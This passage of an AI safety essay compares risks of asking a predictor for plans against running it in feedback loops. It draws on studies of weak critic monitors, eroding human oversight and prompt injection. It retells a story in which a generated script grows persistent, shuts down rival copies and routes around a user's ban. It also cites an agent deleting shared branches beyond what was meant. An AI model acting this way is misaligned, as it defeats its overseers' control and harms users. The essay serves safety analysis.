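Hong and colleagues tested the first assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. Good advice is evidently not enough when the work requires manual skill and the ability to notice when something has gone wrong. The participants could presumably go back to the model when a step failed, so the trial tested something closer to a feedback loop, slowed by the person in it, than a single plan.

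This limits both the good and the harm that advice can do when unskilled people follow it. The limit offers much less protection at the hospital, where surgeons and booking clerks already know how to carry out almost anything the January plan might contain. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't prove that the help had no effect, and the models tested were from mid-2025. Later models may give advice that makes up for a novice's lack of skill, and a robot or program could follow the steps without a novice.

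Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied people's judgement of research plans in *TASTE*. Their test contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experts preferred. They estimate that people match the experts' choice 77% of the time, which is clearly better than guessing but still wrong for about one pair in four.

Such errors add up when people compare many plans. Suppose the hospital has eight plans and chooses between them in pairs, like a knockout tournament. The best plan has to win three comparisons. If the managers make the right choice 77% of the time, it survives with probability

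$$0.77^3 \approx 0.46.$$

If three managers vote on each pair and make mistakes independently, each comparison is right 87% of the time and the best plan survives 65% of the time. Real managers would often make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. On the other hand, some pairs in a real tournament would be easier to judge than those in *TASTE*, because one plan would be obviously bad.

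The 77% figure measures agreement about which proposal is better, not how often people would overlook serious harm in a plan, which is the rate that matters most when they read thousands of candidates. Still, it gives little support to the 5% miss rate assumed for the hospital's reader, especially for plans whose effects appear only months later. The experts' labels may also be wrong, since they often can't tell which research will succeed.

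Having a model make the comparisons would not have helped. The best model in *TASTE* agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, or about 55 of the 92, where guessing would get about 46. Wang (2026) reran the test in November for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, and two newer models scored near chance and one below it. The critic that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues added to their agents did no better at checking single actions. This critic was a second copy of the same model that reviewed every proposed action before the agent could carry it out. Disallowed actions still ended 66% of the runs on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the critic, and another 15% ran out of permitted calls while the two copies disagreed.

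## Which route carries more risk

In the 2025 thread *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, the commenter mattmacdermott wrote that putting an oracle in a scaffolded feedback loop could in principle "easily produce dangerous agency", as reinforcement learning over long periods can, but that getting it to output a plan was much less worrying. mattmacdermott gave no reasons but offered to argue the point separately. Another commenter replied, agreeing with most of the rest of the comment, but thought the plan only "plausibly but not certainly less worrying" and asked for crisp reasons.

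The comparison with reinforcement learning may suggest the reasons. Of the four factors on mattmacdermott's spectrum for training, the Monday program and the January plan differ only in how tight the feedback is. Both aim at the same outcome on 1 July and work through the same hospital, but the program gets an observation every week and the plan gets none. The comparison is imperfect because reinforcement learning leaves a goal in the model's settings, while the Monday program's goal is gone once the program is deleted.

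One can argue that requesting a plan is the less risky route. The steps are set before the world responds, so the plan can't change to get around anyone who resists. Somebody can also read all of it beforehand, and people carry it out. All of this is true of a list of twenty-six schedule changes that a committee reads in January and the staff then make by hand, but it is less true of many other things a predictor might return when someone asks for a plan.

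### When the plan is a program

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells the story of a user who asks a text predictor for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow. The predictor names two online shops. The user asks for a better way, and this time the answer is a short script for the user's computer to run. In outline it does this:

```
for each idea in query("list ideas for getting paperclips"):
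    code = query("write code for this idea: " + idea)
    run(code)
```

The predictor in the story has no goals and no memory, and each query gives it the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. It returns the script because that is a good answer to its prompt, which describes a conversation with a smart language model. A smart helper would know that language models can write simple programs.

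As written, the script has no feedback loop, because it never passes the result of one idea to the next query. If the user ran it, it might crash or place a lot of orders. In the worst case, one query suggests measuring the time remaining and passing it to later queries, and another returns a rewritten script that does so, which creates a feedback loop. Later versions store their results in a database and shut down competing copies. The predictor doesn't improve during this process, and all the persistence comes from the clumsy scripts around it.

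The runaway ending of this scenario assumes that a great many generated programs work, and the scenario is alarming mostly because of that assumption. The beginning is much easier to believe, since programmers now routinely ask models for software that calls other models.

The plan also has an advantage in the story, because the user reads the script, understands it and doesn't run it. The story's author points out that refusing would have been harder if an intelligent agent had been working to get the script run. But refusing this script doesn't prevent similar plans. When the user forbids the predictor to call itself, the predictor recommends sending a similar request to a different model.

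A more ordinary case is asking a predictor what code to put in a hospital robot. This is a plan request, and the predictor gives one answer before the robot moves. Once installed, though, the code reads the robot's sensors many times a second and responds to them. If nobody read the code before installing it, the plan has lost every advantage it had over a feedback loop.

Engineers call fixed instructions open-loop and feedback control closed-loop. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) writes an open-loop policy as $\pi(a_t \mid o_0)$, in which every action depends only on the initial observation $o_0$. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), a language model alone is open-loop and can correct itself only through the feedback path its harness provides. Someone who asks for a program may therefore be asking the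 predictor to write its own harness.

### Plans with branches

A plan can also respond to events without containing any code. "If the private clinic turns out to be slow, open the Saturday theatres" is an unremarkable line in a plan. If each week can turn out in $b$ ways, a plan that provides for everything over $T$ weeks has $b^T$ branches. Suppose that each Friday the waiting list is either shorter, longer or unchanged. Half a year then has

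$$3^{26} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{12}$$

branches, and a manager reading one per second would need about 80,000 years.

Nobody would write out such a plan, but a short rule can specify what the staff do on every branch. For example, the rule could be "If the list has grown, add a Saturday session next week. If it hasn't, change nothing. If a session is cancelled, move it to another site."

A plan that says what to do in every situation is a policy, and the feedback loop amounts to one too. With the same forecasts and an equally thorough search, the two would lead to the same actions. The loop takes less work because it only has to consider what could follow from the hospital's current situation, while the plan's author has to cover in January every situation the hospital might face.

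Unlike a plain list, a plan with branches can adapt to resistance. The line about cancelled sessions works around the booking clerk's objection to Saturday work, just as the Monday program does. It is also easy to approve that line without noticing this effect, because a reader is more likely to attribute a cancelled session to a broken steriliser than to a protest.

The managers can limit this by asking for only a few branches and telling staff to stop if something happens that no branch covers. The plan then stops applying when events become strange, which is when a person should be looking. The Monday program has no such stopping point, because it can always rank the ten options again.

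### Coming back for another plan

Suppose the managers asked for a plain list and the clerk's cancellations have ruined it by March. They will probably go back to the predictor, explain what the clerk is doing and ask what to do now. The new plan takes the clerk into account, so by going back the managers have closed the feedback loop themselves.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how much returning to a model helps. It compares two ways people used Anthropic's Claude in November 2025. When customers' software sent a single request and received a single reply, success fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. In the chat application, where people can reply and ask again, success fell much more slowly,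 and extending the fitted line put the 50% mark at about 19 hours. Appel and colleagues suggest that each turn gives users a chance to correct course.

The gap is large, but this was not an experiment. Users chose their own tasks, and they may use the chat application for just those that benefit from going back and forth. Claude also estimated the success rates and task lengths, and the 19-hour figure is an extrapolation. Still, the gap is in the direction one would expect if feedback also works through people.

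People don't often take one answer and leave, either. Only 32% of the chat conversations in the same data were "directive", down from 39% in August. In these, the user handed over a task and Claude completed it with minimal discussion. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations into the same five types, one of which is called "feedback loop". Not all of the other 68% are loops, because some are people learning about a subject.

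A loop that people close by hand still has some safety advantages over an automatic one. The managers have to notice the setback, describe it and read the reply, and at any point somebody may wonder why the clerk keeps cancelling. The clerk might have a good reason, but the Monday program has no step at which anyone would learn what it is.

### Who reads the plan and who carries it out

Being able to read a plan in advance is an advantage. *Cocoa* (2024) describes a system in which a person and an agent write a plan together and divide up its steps. Users can judge the risks of the steps before any are carried out, and can keep a step that involves passwords for themselves even if the agent could do it. An agent that chooses each step as it goes gives the user no list of steps to review beforehand.

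People who can read a plan before it runs may not read it carefully, however. When participants in the *Cocoa* studies gave most or all of the steps to the agent, they felt its actions took little effort and had little consequence, and they were happy to run it and edit the results afterwards. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which has agents write analysis plans before execution, used a simulated user to answer the agents' questions. The simulated user accepted most plans with little objection, though it was sometimes too cautious. Some plans also contained made-up placeholders, such as an invented email address, which confused the model executing them. A reader could easily mistake such a plan for a finished one.

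A long plan can also be harmful even if no single step is. Suppose step 4 of the January plan sends every patient a letter, using the addresses on file, asking whether they still want surgery. Step 11 removes patients who haven't replied within a month. Step 17 moves the enquiry line's staff to other work. A committee could defend each step, but together they remove patients who have moved house and leave them nobody to ring. A committee that reviews the plan's 26 steps one at a time won't check any of the 2,600 possible combinations of three.

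*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, describes the same difficulty with agents. Innocuous actions can have harmful consequences later, and the number of possible combinations makes these hard to anticipate. A feedback loop makes this problem worse because the three steps would appear in the log weeks apart, whereas with a plan the committee can see all three together in January. The difficulty of checking long plans therefore doesn't imply that loops are easier to check.

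The assumption that people will carry out the plan looks weaker. In an analysis of programming sessions with its coding agent, Anthropic found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. This is nearly the reverse of a requested plan, where the predictor plans and people act. In a hospital, surgeons still have to operate, but software can make most changes to a schedule. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), what matters is how planning connects to execution and how much authority the system has. A plan that goes straight into the booking system may be more dangerous than a feedback loop in which a person must approve every step.

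### Agents by accident

The commenter who thought people can easily make agents by accident, even without feedback, would have rejected the question of which route is riskier, at least in this form. The commenter accepted that people can choose to create agents but was not sure they can easily choose not to.

For example, suppose a hospital clerk asks the predictor which of 500 wordings of a letter would leave the fewest patients on the waiting list, and the mailing software always uses the winner. There is no feedback, because nobody checks the results, and nobody would call a letter a plan. But the wording is still chosen for its effect on the length of the list, and the most effective wording may be one that frightens patients into giving up their places.

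This is a good objection to treating feedback as the only source of danger, because choosing between options by their outcomes is enough to make a harmful method likely. But feedback makes that method hard to stop. If a patients' group persuades people to ignore the letter, the letter stays the same, whereas the Monday program can use feedback to adjust.

### Small steps

Defenders of feedback loops can reply that a loop acts in small steps that people can watch and, in many cases, undo. A single bad decision in a loop is usually easier to reverse than a six-month reorganisation that follows a requested plan.

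The best data on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined nearly a million actions that customers' software had taken through Claude. About 73% seemed to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude made these judgements from limited context and looked at each action in isolation.

A small share of single actions can be a large share of whole tasks. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task of 200 actions would include at least one with probability

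$$1 - 0.992^{200} \approx 0.80.$$

Most irreversible actions would do no harm, since even emailing a customer counts as one. But people who let an agent run for 200 actions probably won't be able to undo everything it did.

In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A written plan would have given the user a chance to say so.

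People may not watch every step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists sparse oversight among the features that set agents apart, because they act between human checkpoints and a fault can persist through many steps before anyone notices. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

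This may not be simple carelessness, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. That suggests they had switched from approving actions to watching for trouble, which is a sensible way to supervise an agent if its mistakes can be undone, but if they can't, the interruption comes too late.

Feedback can also bring in other people's instructions. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) describes a central finding of research on agents: new risks appear when a loop mixes trusted instructions with outside data and gives the model actions to take. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests long tasks on a computer, 27% of successful runs across models stayed safe when an attack was hidden in what the environment returned, compared with 39% when it was placed directly in the instructions. A message that arrives after a plan is written can't change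 what the plan says to do, unless the plan says to follow such messages.

But the lowest figure in those tests came with no attacker involved, when ordinary instructions left something out and only about 7% of successful runs were safe. The agents tended to fill the gap with their own assumptions instead of asking. A requested plan is just as exposed to this. If the request doesn't say that nobody may be removed from the list without treatment, twenty-six steps may be based on the assumption that such removals are allowed.

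### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose that 10% of the plans a predictor writes would do lasting harm, and that the people who read them miss 30% of the harmful ones. If they reject every harmful plan they recognise, the chance of harm from one request is

$$0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.03.$$

Now suppose a loop takes 200 actions, each with a 0.1% chance of doing harm, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one harmful action is

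$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18,$$

which is six times the plan's risk. But if staff can reverse nine in ten of the harmful actions before they do lasting damage, the risk per action falls to 0.01%, and the total to about 2%. The loop is then slightly safer than the plan.

The ranking changes again with other small adjustments:

| Arrangement | Chance of lasting harm |
|---|---|
| One plan, which people read first | 3% |
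| One plan, which a program runs unread | 10% |
| Six plans in turn, because the managers return after each setback | 17% |
| Loop of 200 actions, none reversible | 18% |
| Loop of 200 actions, nine in ten harmful ones reversed | 2% |
| Loop of 26 actions, none reversible | 3% |

The managers who keep returning do nearly as badly as the long loop, although they read every plan. This assumes each new plan is as risky as the first, which probably overstates the risk, since later plans cover fewer weeks. The last row has the same number of actions as the Monday program. Much of the long loop's apparent danger comes from the number of actions it takes.

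With 200 actions, the loop becomes safer than the single plan once staff reverse about 85% of the harmful ones. Staff can reverse an action only if they notice it in time. If 95% of harmful actions could be undone but staff catch only 60% of them in time, the chance of lasting harm is about 8%.

These figures treat all harm as equal, which favours the plan. If a harmful plan injures 50 patients and a harmful action injures one, the plan injures 1.5 patients on average and the unreversed loop only 0.2. The figures also treat the loop's errors as independent. If one wrong belief about the booking system instead causes harmful actions in groups of ten, only about 2% of loops do any harm, but each of those takes ten harmful actions.

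The calculation also leaves out mattmacdermott's concern that a system run in a loop may keep looking for another way when people stop it. If staff refuse to carry out a harmful step in a plain list, that step ends there, but the Monday program would go to the next best option, which may also be harmful. The assumption of a fixed 0.1% per action is therefore most doubtful when someone is resisting, and in those cases it probably makes the loop look safer than it is.

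### Reaching the same result by a weaker route

Comparing the routes with the same predictor may also overstate the loop's relative risk. One commenter objected that less agentic training might need more computing power to reach the same ability, which could bring agency back. The objection applies equally to plans and loops when outside pressure requires a certain level of ability.

The private clinic is a simple example. The best fixed plan had a 0.20 chance of meeting the target, and a loop that first spent a week finding out whether the clinic was fast or slow had 0.25. Suppose the health ministry insists on 0.25. A fixed plan can reach it if the predictor can already tell in January which kind of clinic it is. The hospital would use the clinic if it is fast, with a 0.30 chance of success, and Saturday theatres if it is slow, with 0.20, and the average is

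$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.30 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.20 = 0.25.$$

The managers can therefore do without feedback if they get a better predictor. But that predictor will also be better at everything else, including finding ways to remove patients without a committee noticing. A weaker predictor in a supervised feedback loop might well be safer than a much stronger one that writes plans.

The extra ability might be unattainable, because some facts don't exist yet in January. The plan also doesn't always take more computing power. In the block-stacking experiment by Göbel and colleagues, the loop used far more tokens. The objection is strongest where the world is uncertain and an easy trial would settle the question. Nobody knows how the extra computing power and the missing feedback balance out in general. The commenter thought the answer might depend on which ability one needs, and was unsure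 whether anyone could work it out without experiments.

### Competition between tools and agents

Even if requesting plans is safer, people may not keep doing it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that systems that act will outcompete systems that only inform people.

One is economic. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If people take up a share $h$ of the time and everything else becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

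$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s} < \frac{1}{h}.$$

Gwern gives the example of a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision. However fast the program gets, trading cannot become more than twice as fast until the firm removes the overseer. People may also stop contributing anything useful. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and programs, the human players at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People check a tool less as they come to trust it, and they gradually lose the skill to check it.

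The other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or how long to think will learn more from the same effort than one that can't. Gwern gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can choose to only communicate. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and that it looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

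Some of this evidence concerns a different kind of loop, training on outcomes, which changes the model. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Its success is weak evidence about what a scaffold can get from a predictor that stays fixed. The economic argument does apply directly to scaffolds, and the market has mostly fit Gwern's view since, with AI companies now routinely selling agents.

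The pressure to remove human approval will vary. At the hospital, operations and recovery take weeks, while a committee meeting takes an afternoon. If approval accounts for 1% of the time, removing it makes the process at most about 1% faster, which is a poor reason to give up a check on patients' safety. A trading firm has more to gain, because approval can take much longer than the trade itself. Gwern also accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change, and cites a dissenter, Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the advantages of agency.

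Competition can also make the cautious route dangerous for everyone else. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) discusses using a predictor to write plans for reducing the risk from AI, for people to carry out. It weighs the danger that the plans or the predictor are unsafe against "timeout risk", the risk that doing too little lets somebody else cause a catastrophe. Unlike a hospital, an AI developer might have such a rival. It could use the same argument to justify a feedback loop, so it would be wise to ask for evidence that the rival is really close.

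### What decides the ranking

For a short list of steps that people read, carry out themselves and don't renew, mattmacdermott's ranking seems right, mainly because nothing more happens once somebody stops. For the plans people actually request, "plausibly but not certainly" is the better verdict, because the plan may be a program, software may carry it out, and the user will often ask again within the week. A short, slow loop with reversible actions and an attentive supervisor can be safer than any of those plans.

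| Factor | The plan is riskier when | The loop is riskier when |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer | It is code, or has branches that override objections | The alternative is a plain list |
| Execution | Software carries it out unread | Software acts without approval between checks |
| Search | A program picks the best of very many candidates | It can keep generating new options for months |
| Number of actions | One approval covers a long, interlocking sequence | Hundreds of actions each carry a small risk |
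| Reversibility | It commits the hospital to a large change at once | Staff can't undo its actions, or notice them too late |
| Resistance | The plan already provides for it | People object in ways nobody foresaw |
| Outside information | Conditions change and nobody updates the plan | Strangers can write what the system reads |
| Return visits | Users come back after every setback | It never has to stop and ask |
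| Ability required | Only a much stronger predictor can do without feedback | A modest predictor could have planned the task in advance |
| Competition | Pressure for speed wears down the checking | Pressure for speed removes the supervisor |
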